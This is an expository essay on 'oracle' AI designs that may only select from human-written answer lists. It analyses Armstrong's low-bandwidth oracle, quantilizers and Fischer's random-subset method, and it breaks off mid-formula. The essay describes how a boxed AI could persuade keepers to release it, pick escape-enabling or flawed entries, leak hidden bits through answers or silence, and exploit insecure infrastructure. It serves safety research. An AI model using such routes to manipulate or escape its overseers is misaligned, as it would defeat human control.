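# AI systems that may only choose from human-written answers: who holds the influence

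## What it means to let an AI pick only from a written list

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Most oracles compose their replies in free text, as chatbots do, and such a reply is called an open answer. One proposal for making a powerful oracle safer is to have people write a list of answers beforehand and let the AI reply only by picking one, so that nobody reads a sentence the AI composed. The AI still has some influence because people act on its pick. The people who wrote the list also have influence because they decided what the AI could pick from.

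The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* entry in the web forum LessWrong's encyclopedia. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and examines ways to control one. It concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs that act freely.

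Stuart Armstrong, the first of the three, gave a political reason for that preference in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). Libertarians and communists would each want to build their own values into an AI that acts for itself, but both could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The argument works well for factual questions but weakens when someone asks the oracle what to do, because the right answer to "which of these projects deserves the money?" depends on the values the groups dispute. In the LessWrong entry's taxonomy, a system for such questions is an "advisor", and making one safe is as hard as building an AI that fully shares human values.

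### How an answer changes things

An AI confined to a box can still affect the world through people who read its answers and then, for example, buy a share or sign a contract they otherwise would not have. Armstrong's 2013 paper focuses on the crude form of this, in which an AI persuades its keepers to release it. His evidence was an informal experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who played a boxed AI against people who would earn $10 for keeping him in. Using argument alone, he persuaded three of the five to let him out. Five games between humans can't establish how often an AI would succeed, but they do count against the idea that an AI is harmless if it can only communicate in words. Armstrong also described less overt routes. An oracle could provide a useful technology with an undetectable defect, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off.

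An oracle can influence events without a bad motive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated an oracle that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers read the forecasts. Each company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was on course for a profit of 6 and the oracle published a forecast of 6, the profit came to 7.8. The forecast was wrong because people had read it. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). An oracle that learned from its published record would drift towards 10.5 and raise the company's profit by three quarters, even though it was trained only for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained theirs only on forecasts that nobody read, so it kept forecasting 6. A self-fulfilling answer is one that becomes true, or becomes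 the best one, because the oracle gave it.

### From three permitted words to a list

If the danger of an oracle lies in what it can say, one response is to limit its possible answers. Armstrong's 2013 paper, which draws on his joint work with Sandberg and Bostrom, describes an oracle that can only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such an oracle would need considerably longer to persuade anyone to do anything. But each further question gives it another chance to pass on a hidden message. Richer answers, such as the first three significant figures of a probability, raise the risk per question but reduce the number of questions people need to ask.

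Armstrong then conceded the point that matters most for lists, which is that the limit does nothing to stop an oracle from "manipulating us through the contents of its answers" and so pushing human development in particular directions. If a government asked such an oracle about a hundred technologies in turn and followed every one-word answer, it would be letting the oracle steer the country.

When the list holds only three generic words, all the content is in the question, so whoever phrases the questions decides which courses of action come up. Later versions moved the content into the list itself. Armstrong had been working on an AI whose output had to be something that a source other than the AI could credibly have produced. His first candidate for that source was a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain. *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015), a LessWrong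 post, replaced the emulation with something much simpler. If the question is which of a thousand stocks will rise most over the year, the other source can be an algorithm that names a stock at random. Each stock has a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 of being named, and people know all the possible answers before the AI runs. In an edit to the post, Armstrong added the version most relevant here, in which online users submit answers and the AI selects the best one. If the AI is off, a random submission goes out instead.

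Ryan Carey, one of two readers who replied under the post, called a multiple-choice AI with human-suggested options "the most obvious option for avoiding unhumanlike behaviour". He suggested that such an AI might search the whole space of solutions and then return the human proposal nearest to what it found, much as one might solve a problem in fractions and round to whole numbers. This can pick a different proposal than ranking them against one another would, because the proposal nearest to an excellent plan may lack the one component that made the plan work.

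Paul Christiano, the other reader, preferred to get humanlike behaviour by imitation, where the AI learns to produce output that an evaluator cannot tell from a person's. On a few occasions people leave the AI off or shred what it wrote, and the AI incurs a penalty if an observer could tell those two cases apart. One advantage he claimed was that nobody would have to stick to "what are essentially multiple-choice questions". Imitation does allow that freedom, but it relies on an evaluator who may miss a difference. A list guarantees that a person wrote each option, but not that a person would have picked the same one.

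The name Selective Oracle dates from 2016. Armstrong's index of his own posts, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, lists "Confirmed Selective Oracle" under 10 June of that year. A Selective Oracle must choose from a small set of predetermined answers. "Confirmed" means that someone later checks how the choice turned out. In Armstrong's example, the oracle names one of 1,000 stocks, and a year later a person types in that stock's rank among the 1,000. The oracle's only objective is to make that number small, so nobody has to define truth or accuracy for it.

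Armstrong himself pointed out a weakness in the design. If any entry on the list would lead to the AI's release, the AI will select it, which is one reason to keep the list short. The pick must also still be right after people have heard it and perhaps bought the stock. Armstrong's *Three Oracle designs* (20 July 2016) includes what looks like the same design, called a "Verified Selective Agent". In 2017, he and O'Rourke formally modelled an oracle with a restricted list, which they called a low-bandwidth oracle.

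### A foundation with twenty proposals

Suppose a foundation has 20 project proposals written by people and an AI that has read them all. The AI may return only the number of one proposal. The foundation asks which project to fund, the AI returns 7, and the foundation funds proposal 7. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar case, in which an oracle picks from a list the research project most likely to succeed.

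The list-writer is the person, institution or AI that decides which answers are on the list and how they are worded. In the foundation, several people share this role. Applicants draft the proposals, a programme officer rejects most of them, and an assistant may write the summaries that the AI sees. Together they control which replies are possible. The AI is the chooser and controls which of those replies is given. The board is the reader, which receives the number and controls what, if anything, happens next.

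How much each of these decisions matters depends on the other two. If the board always funds the proposal whose number it receives, the AI is in effect making the board's decision. The board keeps most of that decision if it reads all 20 proposals and counts the AI's choice as one vote. If the programme officer lets through 20 near-copies of a single plan, the AI has almost nothing to decide.

The chooser's share can be measured by the selection effect, which is the difference between the result of the chooser's pick and the average result of a random draw from the same list. If the average proposal would help 1,000 people and number 7 would help 1,800, the selection effect of picking number 7 is 800 people. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this kind of baseline in their procedure for research grants. They fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random from the list, then reward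 the oracle based on the difference between the two results. This is expensive because half the grants go to randomly chosen projects. A random draw is also a poor estimate of what the board would have chosen without the AI. If the board would have chosen number 7 anyway, the selection effect would still be 800 people, even though the AI changed nothing.

The AI's pick can also do damage if the list contains a flawed option, which is an entry that looks acceptable to the list-writer but would do harm if someone followed it. For example, proposal 13 might describe a water-treatment process with a toxic by-product that neither the applicant nor the programme officer noticed. The list ensures that the AI did not write proposal 13, but whether the AI picks it depends on the AI's goals and on how much more it understands than the people who checked the list.

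The list reduces only some of the dangers that Armstrong described for oracles in general. It deals best with persuasion, because the AI cannot flatter or threaten anyone with a bare number. People can also inspect every possible reply before they ask the question, whereas they can inspect an open answer only after the AI has written it. The AI can no longer design a technology with a hidden defect, though it can still pick one that a human designed by mistake. The list does not reduce dependence, since a foundation that has dismissed its reviewers relies on the number 7 as heavily as it would on an essay in favour of project 7. If the AI picks one proposal a year for 20 years, it may also turn a whole research field towards one approach, even though a person wrote every plan that gets a grant. Armstrong's warning about the three-word oracle still applies to that foundation.

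### Where the influence could go

The programme officer who drew up the list of 20 proposals may have rejected a twenty-first that was better than all the rest, and no AI, however able, can choose a proposal that isn't listed. The officer's influence over how the listed proposals fare is harder to judge. The same project might fare differently with a dull title than with an exciting one, or in first place than in last, and only experiments can show how much a given AI reacts to such things. The choice is forced if the list has no entry for "none of these" or "I decline". Even if all 20 proposals are bad, the AI must then return a number, and the board may well take it for a recommendation. Adding a "fund none" entry is a small change to the list, but it allows the AI to block every applicant at once.

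One number out of 20 carries only a little over four bits of information, but the board spends money on the project that the number refers to. If one of the 20 proposals is far better or far worse than the others, a chooser that can tell which one it is has a good deal of power over the result.

Suppose the foundation then has an AI draft the proposals because drafting them has become tedious. Carey's case for the multiple-choice design relied on people suggesting the options, which they no longer do. The list kept persuasive writing out of the AI's reply, but the proposals themselves can now contain it. The arrangement keeps some of its value, because people could still read the 20 proposals before the choosing starts, and 20 texts are easier to check than everything an AI might say. How much it keeps probably depends on whether the drafter and the chooser are one system, or two that could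 work together. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a related worry about two oracles that each supply half of an answer, where the halves are harmless apart but dangerous together.

However, an AI that can only give a number is less useful. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the extreme example of a system that reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build one safely, but the encyclopedia's contributors could not see how to use it to save the world. In the foundation's more ordinary case, the AI may have worked out that proposals 3 and 11 would succeed only together, or that the budget of number 7 contains an arithmetic error, but it has no way to tell the board. An open answer would let the AI pass on these remarks, but it could also include anything else the AI chose to write, and nobody would have checked the text before the board read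 it.

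## The formal case for a restricted list, and what it assumes

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle gives a precise reason for accepting the limits of an AI that can return only a number. Their model assumes that the AI may be far cleverer than its keepers and will exploit any reply that helps it escape, but makes much more optimistic assumptions about the people who write the list of answers.

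### The argument step by step

The oracle earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each answer, and it always gives the answer that it expects to earn the most. M is the set of all answers it could give. At least one answer in M would lead people to release the oracle, perhaps because it is a very persuasive argument or contains instructions whose purpose they don't understand. D, for dangerous, is the set of all such answers. Once released, the oracle can seize control of its reward and set it to 1.

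Suppose people ask a question whose best honest answer earns 0.9. Any reply in D earns 1, so the oracle gives one of those, even though it could have answered well. A cleverer oracle makes this worse, because it is better at finding replies in D.

The remedy is to replace M with a list L from which people have removed every member of D. The highest reward the oracle can now get is 0.9, which it gets by answering honestly. The proof is simply that if L and D share no entry, the best entry in L cannot be an escape. Because the argument assumes no limit on the oracle's intelligence, Armstrong and O'Rorke consider the design usable even for a potential superintelligence.

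Nobody could do the same for open answers, because M is too large to inspect. Even if replies were limited to 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, there would be about 10^143 of them.

The guarantee against escape also holds whatever the AI is trying to do. If no entry leads to release, the AI cannot get out by picking one, whether it picks to earn reward, at random or to frustrate its operators. The reward is meant only to make the AI pick a good entry. That half of the argument is weaker because it assumes that an AI trained on a reward will go on to pursue that reward.

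In 2019, a commenter objected to this style of reasoning under Armstrong's forum post *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. The commenter wanted evidence that training would find an AI that doesn't manipulate, rather than an argument that the AI won't manipulate because doing so brings no reward. If the objection is right, a clean list still prevents escape, but people have less reason to trust the AI's pick.

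### What the list-writer has to know

This leaves the difficulty with the list-writer, who must know that L and D do not overlap. Reading the entries may not be enough, because whether an entry belongs to D depends on what people would do after receiving it. "Yes" is harmless as an answer to a question about the weather. But one entrant in *Contest* suggested asking whether to release an AI that its makers believed was safe, and answering "yes" to that question would let the AI escape. Another commenter replied that the point of a short list is to reduce manipulation, so nobody should let the oracle control them "with a single bit".

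Other dangerous entries would be harder to spot. Suppose proposal 16 on the foundation's list would fund moving the foundation's computers to a cheaper hosting company with poor security. The programme officer would see this as routine office business, but an oracle that understands the company's weaknesses would see a way to escape and pick the proposal for that reason. So overlooking one bad entry in a thousand creates far more than a one-in-a-thousand risk.

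Armstrong and O'Rorke propose keeping the list short. People who are unsure how long a message can safely be may have to use a much smaller list than they would like. Asking several short questions at once does not avoid this limit, because answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together. The oracle's reward must also end with each question, so that it gains nothing later by giving a bad answer now. When a reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* asked whether this assumed that the AI would play nice, Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward and so can, in theory, define it to end with each question.

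Throughout, "dangerous" means only that an entry leads to the oracle's release. A proposal that would poison a river but leave the AI in its box is not in D, so the list-writer could keep it on the list and the proof would still hold.

### Answers that change what they describe

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer and act on it, so the answer has already affected the world by the time the oracle receives its reward. How much this matters depends on the question.

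For some questions, the best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it. One entrant in *Contest* proposed asking whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within a given time, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers. "No" earns nothing. "Yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake comes and loses 1 if it doesn't, where p is a threshold that people choose. If the oracle puts the probability of an earthquake at q, "yes" earns on average q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1, which is above zero only when q is greater than p. With p set at 10%, "yes" means the oracle puts the risk above 10%. Because the answer cannot affect whether the earthquake happens, a reward-seeking oracle does best by reporting what it expects.

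For other questions, naming an option makes it likelier to come out on top. If an oracle names the stock that will rise most, people may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that such an answer can still be informative if the question is "top answer preserving", which means that the answer that would be best if nobody heard it is still best when people do. To put this in symbols, let r₀(a) be the reward for answer a if nobody reads it, and r₁(a) the reward if people read it and act on it. Let a* be the entry in L with the highest r₀. The question is top answer preserving if

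r₁(a*) ≥ r₁(a) for every a in L.

Suppose an oracle names one of three stocks, and its reward depends only on where that stock ranks. Without any announcement, P would rise by 12% over the year, Q by 9% and R by 3%, but naming a stock adds five percentage points to its rise. If the oracle names P, then P rises by 17% and comes first, so the condition holds. But if the oracle names Q, then Q rises by 14%, beats P's 12% and also comes first. Only R would earn less, because an 8% rise leaves it third. The condition ensures that the honest answer earns as much as any other, but another answer can earn just as much, and the reward then doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

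Rewarding the size of the rise instead of the rank would break this tie in favour of P, but it would create a different problem if small companies react more strongly to being named. If being named adds ten points to Q, Q rises by 19%, more than P's 17%, and the question is no longer top answer preserving. In Armstrong's stock example for the contest, the programmer sensibly invests discreetly. If naming a stock adds only two points, Q rises by 11% and P is the sole right answer again.

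Armstrong and O'Rorke say that the oracle determines the outcome when being named matters more than any difference between the options. Suppose a group of funders asks which of four research approaches will lead its field in five years, and they all back the one the oracle names. Whichever answer the oracle gave would come true, so the AI would be deciding which approach leads, even though the funders think they asked for a forecast.

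When four answers would all come true, a reward for accuracy distinguishes them only by how certain each one is to do so. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum essay, oracles scored on accuracy have an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable. The funders would then probably get the approach whose success is easiest to guarantee, which may not be the one that does the most good.

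A list at least limits how strange the result can be. The essay *Predicting perverse donors* describes an AI that can only make predictions, but whose predictions lead people into strategies they had never thought of. Restricting the oracle to a list prevents it from creating a fifth approach by naming it, though it can still decide which of the four familiar approaches wins.

### Checking the pick against a random rival

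In the project-funding case, the AI openly makes a choice rather than a forecast. Armstrong's version for the contest still compares that choice with a random one but simplifies the reward. The oracle names team A, people draw team B at random, and the oracle earns its reward if they judge after a year that A did better, so in effect it is predicting their later opinion.

The 2017 version rewards the oracle according to how much better A did, which can change its pick. Suppose most projects would help 900 people each. Project X would certainly help 1,000, while Project Y has an even chance of helping 5,000 people or none. An oracle rewarded for winning picks X, because X beats an ordinary rival every time and Y does so only half the time. An oracle rewarded for the margin picks Y, which helps 2,500 people on average. Whoever chooses the scoring rule therefore decides how much risk the foundation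 takes, without changing the list.

The check is a good way to expose an oracle whose picks are worthless, but it is slow. Such an oracle would beat a random rival about half the time, so its chance of winning nine or more comparisons out of ten is about 1%. One comparison reveals very little, and at one grant a year, ten comparisons take ten years.

The check is poor at exposing an oracle that could have done better. With 20 proposals, the third best beats a random rival 17 times out of 19, or 89% of the time. Suppose an AI with aims of its own always picks the third-best proposal because it serves those aims. The foundation would see about nine wins in ten and be pleased. This can't happen in the model, because the oracle wants only reward and the best proposal earns more, but the check can't show that a particular AI fits the model.

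Both results also depend on the judges. In Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), a user called William_S shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions for an idea that applies the funding check to thoughts. People write down possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one, people pick another at random, and they spend a fixed period thinking about both before judging which was more useful. This use of a list is attractive because an unhelpful pick only wastes some thinking. In a very similar entry in *Contest*, the oracle would pick the paragraph most worth further study. The entry included the objection that the oracle would maximise apparent insight, which may differ from actual insight. The reply was that this would remain a problem until somebody could measure actual insight.

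Judges may also favour the oracle's pick because they know the oracle chose it. If a foundation announces that the AI chose team A, the best staff may leave team B for team A, and an oracle rewarded for the margin between the teams gains as much from B's decline as from A's success. Contestants suggested hiding the pick. In one design, the oracle picks the most underrated comment on a forum, and judges then see that comment mixed in with random ones.

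A more elaborate entry starts with descriptions of a million experiments. The oracle ranks them all, but a computer program keeps the ranking secret and draws three experiments at random for people to carry out. A panel ranks the three results, and the oracle scores only if its ranking agrees. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten experiments in random order. This removes the bias but makes the design less safe, because there are about 3 × 10^53 ways to choose ten experiments from a million, and no list-writer could confirm that every combination is harmless.

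### When a listed action would stop a hostile AI

Another entry in *Contest* extended the same approach to all kinds of decisions. People write a list of possible actions, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, and people carry it out. After a set time, judges reward the oracle based on how things went. A commenter asked what would happen if a hostile AI were about to arise and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI, once it had won, could give the oracle the maximum reward.

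Suppose, for illustration, that the list contains "inspect the data centres", which would stop the hostile AI, and "build a new laboratory", which would not. If people inspect, the judges later give the oracle a reward of 0.75, and no more because they never see the disaster they avoided. If people build, there is a probability h that the hostile AI takes over before the judging and sets the reward to 1. Otherwise, the judges give 0.70. Building then earns h + 0.70(1 − h) on average, which exceeds 0.75 when h is greater than one in six.

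People proposed both actions, both are sensible, and neither releases the oracle, so the list passes Armstrong and O'Rorke's test. Readers would not find a recommendation to build a laboratory odd.

The scenario needs several things to go wrong together. The hostile AI has to win before the question's period ends, which is a reason to keep that period short. It must also be the sort of AI that would reward the oracle for help it no longer needs. The commenter thought this danger milder than the one with open answers, where a future hostile AI could in effect write the message that people read today. Armstrong awarded $150 for discovering that worse problem, in which oracles with overlapping question periods relay such a message back in time.

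### Harm that the model does not count

In 2013, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already listed traps and dependence on the oracle among the dangers, and either can harm people even if the AI stays in its box. The later model covers fewer dangers so that its result can be proved.

One kind of harm comes from who else reads the answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender, an attacker and an AI whose advice reaches both, because it can't tell them apart. In one of the paper's games, a treasure lies in one of two places and the AI knows which, so its list has two possible answers. If only the defender hears the answer, the defender gets three quarters of the treasure on average. If the attacker hears it too, they split the treasure, and each gets the half they would have expected without any AI. Neither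 answer on the list leads to escape, but the correct one doesn't help the defender when the attacker also hears it.

The wording of the list can fix this. In another of their games there are four equally likely situations. Public knowledge helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI announces the exact situation, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If one vague message covers both situations that favour the attacker, the defender's payoff rises to 3/4. The defender therefore does better with a list of three entries than with a list of four, and the improvement comes from the person who merged two of them.

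An entry that means "nothing to report" can also do harm. Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can prove publicly which it is. Without the AI, the attacker risks only a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. An AI that is trying to help will announce strength whenever the defender is strong. The attacker then stays away, and the defender's payoff is 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender a payoff of −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. These games are about conflict, so they apply better to a government deciding which bridge to guard than to a foundation comparing charities.

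The foundation should worry more about whom the oracle's picks favour. Suppose proposals 7 and 12 would each help 1,800 people, but the first would help people in the capital and the second farmers. The judges would give both the same score, so the oracle's reward is the same either way, and the formal model doesn't determine which one it picks. If a slight bias towards the capital decided every such tie for 20 years, the farmers would lose a lot of money. Comparing each pick with a random rival would not reveal this bias.

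The other winning idea for low-bandwidth questions, by the user Wei Dai, shows how much the AI could decide even if no entry on its list is dangerous in the model's sense. The list pairs every location on Earth with places to look there, such as a basement or a browser's history, and the oracle picks the pair most likely to hold evidence of a serious crime. The police search there and, if they find enough, search the suspect more thoroughly. The oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Wei Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state". The reward does not reflect searches of innocent people's homes, or serious criminals whom the oracle never names.

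## How much a chooser can do with a list of a given length

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof holds only if the list L has no dangerous entries, and a real list-writer will sometimes miss one. Suppose the programme officer who checks the foundation's 20 proposals occasionally lets a flawed one through. Whether the foundation funds it depends on how the AI chooses, but the length of the list limits how much worse a hostile AI can make things.

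### One missed flaw

Suppose each entry on the list is flawed with probability p, independently of the others. If the AI picks at random, the foundation funds a flawed proposal with probability p, however long the list is.

A hostile chooser recognises every flawed option and picks one whenever it can. It fails only if all n entries are sound. Each is sound with probability 1 − p, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the hostile chooser succeeds with probability

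1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The limit np comes from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several things happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The limit holds whether or not the flaws are independent.

If p, the chance that an answer is flawed, is 1%, a hostile chooser finds a flawed option 18% of the time on a list of 20 and 63% of the time on a list of 100. With a list of 20, it can therefore make harm about 18 times as likely as a random pick would. Whatever the value of p, it could never make harm more than 20 times as likely.

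An AI with no wish to do harm would stay near 1% if flaws were unrelated to how good a proposal looks, but they can easily be related. The water-treatment process with the toxic by-product may look cheap because nobody has costed the by-product. If one of 20 proposals is flawed and is three times as likely as any other to look best, an honest AI that picks the best-looking proposal will choose the flawed one 3 times in 22, or 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a random draw.

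The ceiling also applies only to a single question, and foundations ask more than one. Over 20 annual rounds, the hostile chooser sees 400 entries and has a 98% chance of finding at least one flawed entry. Random picks would have an 18% chance of leading to at least one flawed grant over the same period.

### What checking and shortening are worth

Suppose a second check catches 90% of the flawed proposals, and the officer replaces them with others that have passed the same check. About 0.1% of the entries are then flawed, and the hostile chooser's chance on a list of 20 falls from 18% to about 2%. If the officer instead shows the AI only five of the 20 proposals, drawn at random, the chance falls to 5%. Doing both lowers it to 0.5%.

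Checking takes labour, while drawing five at random throws away good proposals. The best of the 20 is among the five only a quarter of the time, and on average the best of the five ranks between third and fourth in the full list.

How much an honest chooser loses on a shorter list depends on how the proposals vary. Suppose the number of people each proposal helps follows a bell curve, with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 200.

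| Entries on the list | Hostile chooser finds a flaw, p = 1% | Hostile chooser finds a flaw, p = 0.1% | People helped by the best entry, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 1,233 |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 1,373 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1,502 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1,648 |

Lengthening the list from 20 entries to 100 helps another 129 people and more than triples the hostile chooser's chance at p = 1%. This is a good argument for short lists if the projects' benefits follow a bell curve. But in a field where one project in a thousand does most of the good, a long list helps an honest chooser much more, and a foundation might reasonably accept the extra risk.

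### Picking at random from the best

So far the AI has always picked its favourite answer. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, proposed a design she called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in a given situation, weighted by how likely a person is to do it. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random.

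Taylor was concerned that goals leave out things that matter. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer, which might do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximiser would do this if that scored highest. A quantilizer would be less likely to, because people rarely propose it.

She also proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing an action from the human distribution. When q is 10%, the quantilizer discards nine tenths of the distribution, which makes each remaining action ten times as likely. Expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold, even if every harmful action remains. When q is 1%, it can rise at most a hundredfold.

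The np limit is the same result applied to a list. With 20 equally likely entries, an AI that takes its favourite is using q = 1/20, so its multiplier is at most 20. If the AI instead ranks the entries and someone picks at random from its top five, q is 1/4, and a hostile chooser gets a flawed proposal funded about 4% of the time instead of 18%. This is slightly better than the 5% when the AI chooses freely from a random five. An honest AI also does slightly better this way, since the funded proposal ranks third on average. A person or a separate program has to make the random pick, because a hostile AI would only pretend to.

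The multiplier applies to the size of the harm as well as to its probability. The worst proposal on a list of 20 can do no more harm than all 20 combined, which is on average 20 times the harm of one. So if applicants write proposals much as people ordinarily do, an AI that picks from the list can cause, on average, at most 20 times the harm of an ordinary human proposal, whatever its goals. This limit doesn't apply to an AI that writes its own answer, because it may compose a plan that no applicant would ever have written.

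According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low. Taylor pointed out several weaknesses. The results depend heavily on how people specify the distribution. If nearly all ordinary actions are useless for the task, drawing from the top tenth will usually return a useless one. If only one human plan in a million would work, people would have to set q at about a millionth to get it reliably, and harm could then reach a million times the human level.

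Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, because the multipliers compound. Suppose that two of the foundation's 20 proposals each year use the same approach. A random funder would have a 10% chance of backing that approach in any one year, and a one in ten billion chance of backing it ten years in a row. An AI that favours the approach can back it every year. Each pick is then ten times likelier than chance, but the run of ten is ten billion times likelier. If the harm comes from the whole run, as it does when a field loses all its alternatives, a ceiling on the multiplier for each pick offers little protection.

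The guarantee also relies on people's ordinary actions doing little harm. The forum essay *When to use quantilization* explains the intuition that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the AI's reward, but ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If people's ordinary actions already do a lot of harm, a limit of ten times that amount is not reassuring.

In Taylor's original setting, whatever the reward leaves out can only make things worse, so benefits can't cancel harms in the average. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 proposals would each save 1,000 people and the other ten would each kill 1,000. The average effect is zero, so a ceiling of 20 times the average is also zero, yet a hostile chooser can cause 1,000 deaths with one pick. The ceiling has to be calculated from the harms alone, which here average 500 deaths per proposal.

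### Making an untrusted AI answer from a random subset

Choosing among the top five by die roll works because people can see the whole ranking. There are far too many possible open answers to rank this way. Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposed a way to get a similar effect from an AI that is very good at finding answers but may have aims of its own.

Suppose people want a bridge design and can write a program that checks whether a design carries the required load within the budget. S is the set of designs that pass, and D is the subset that is dangerous because those designs also serve some aim of the AI's. Fischer requires the AI to find a design that passes the check and also satisfies a random rule, which the AI does not control and which admits only one in m possible answers.

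He took the idea from the puzzles that computers solve to add entries to a blockchain. People randomly choose a function that turns every possible answer into a number from 0 to m − 1, and they accept only answers whose number is 0. Nobody needs to write out the accepted answers, and anyone can check an answer by running the function on it.

Each dangerous answer passes the rule with probability 1/m, so by the union bound, the chance that any of them passes is at most the number of dangerous answers divided by m. About one acceptable answer in m also passes, so if there are far more than m acceptable answers, some will almost certainly remain for the AI to find.

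Suppose there are 10¹⁵ acceptable designs, of which 10⁵ are dangerous, and people set m at 10¹⁰. The chance that any dangerous design survives is at most 1 in 100,000. About 100,000 acceptable designs survive, and by Fischer's proof the chance that none does is also below 1 in 100,000. However cleverly the AI searches the survivors, it will almost certainly find no dangerous design.

Showing the foundation's AI a random five of the 20 proposals is the same method with m = 4. The full list contains 0.2 flawed proposals on average, and dividing that by 4 gives the earlier 5% ceiling. The method does much better with the bridge because only one in ten billion designs is dangerous, while one in a hundred proposals is flawed. It needs an enormous supply of acceptable answers, which a list that people write by hand never has.

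People can raise m until only about one acceptable answer remains. The AI then has no real choice, and the result is close to a random draw from all acceptable answers. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes this as an approximate quantilizer, with the pass mark as the cut-off for the top fraction. However, sometimes no answer remains at all. If the rule is truly random and one answer is expected to remain on average, this happens 37% of the time.

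Fischer said he did not know how to choose m in practice. He thought a wide range of values would work, because plans to take over the world are so hard to devise that they must be many orders of magnitude rarer than acceptable ones. A commenter doubted this for very ambitious tasks, since any technology that could transform the world could probably also be used to seize it. Fischer accepted a version of this point and said people should use the method only for goals that most acceptable answers would achieve without, for example, letting the oracle out. He regarded the method as a last resort and would rather nobody built such an oracle.

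The AI could also claim to have found nothing, which may tempt people to lower m and try again. In the bridge example, lowering m from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴ would let about ten dangerous designs through, and the AI could then return one. Fischer suggested comparing the answers of different oracles, which would expose one that withheld an answer. He noted that this would fail if every sufficiently capable oracle adopted the same strategy.

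Even if m stays the same, the AI can send one bit per question by answering or staying silent. A "fund none" entry on the foundation's list lets it send the same signal. A commenter wondered whether an oracle could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", which would take about 8,000 questions at one bit per question. Fischer thought the danger could be a good bit worse if the oracle tricked people into asking more questions, or different ones.

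### Two respectable databases

The pseudonymous writer gwern disputed the assumption that dangerous answers are rare. Fischer's argument covers plans crafted to do harm, but a plan can also do harm through what it omits, and most plans omit a great deal. In gwern's example, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, examine the plan many times and find nothing suspicious. A day after they run it, a copy of the oracle is circulating on the internet, because the plan included no step to secure the database it used. The oracle had not schemed to escape, but had left out that step because nobody asked for security.

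Fischer replied that this was ordinary computer security, which people could handle by keeping the oracle's machine offline and running the plan on another one. He thought removing a superintelligent adversary from the problem would be extremely useful even if accidents remained. He accepted that the method could not help if other people were less careful, which was gwern's larger worry.

Then gwern combined carelessness with a small amount of malice. Suppose the oracle can make one unnoticed choice between two respectable databases. Both would suit the plan, but users commonly leave one of them insecure. A hostile oracle picks that one every time and truthfully cites its convenience. This single bit of choice raises the oracle's chance of escape from almost nothing to almost certainty.

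Another commenter objected that this was an important bit rather than a random one. If Fischer's rule leaves two acceptable plans, the oracle can choose between these complete plans, which chance has selected, but it cannot change the one detail it cares about. Fischer agreed and added that measuring optimisation in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

The objection is correct, but it helps less when the insecure choice is common. Suppose half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database. With two surviving plans, the oracle has at least one insecure plan to pick 75% of the time, and with seven it has one 99% of the time. A random draw would give an insecure plan 50% of the time, so most of the danger was present before the oracle chose. If only one acceptable plan in a thousand were insecure, the oracle would have an insecure plan among two survivors only 0.2%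 of the time, and Fischer's method would work as he intended.

They therefore disagree about how many acceptable answers are harmful, which varies with the task. Neither offered an estimate. For a mathematical proof that a computer can check, harmful answers are probably very rare, and even a sceptical commenter thought this use was fairly safe. For a plan with hundreds of ordinary steps that busy people will carry out, gwern's guess seems better.

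### What the number of entries does not measure

The same exchange shows that the number of options is a poor measure of a chooser's power. An AI that tells a mayor whether to evacuate the city has far more power than one that picks among 1,000 near-identical pen suppliers.

The selection effect captures the difference because it depends on consequences. On any list of n entries, the best entry can beat the average by at most

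σ × √(n − 1),

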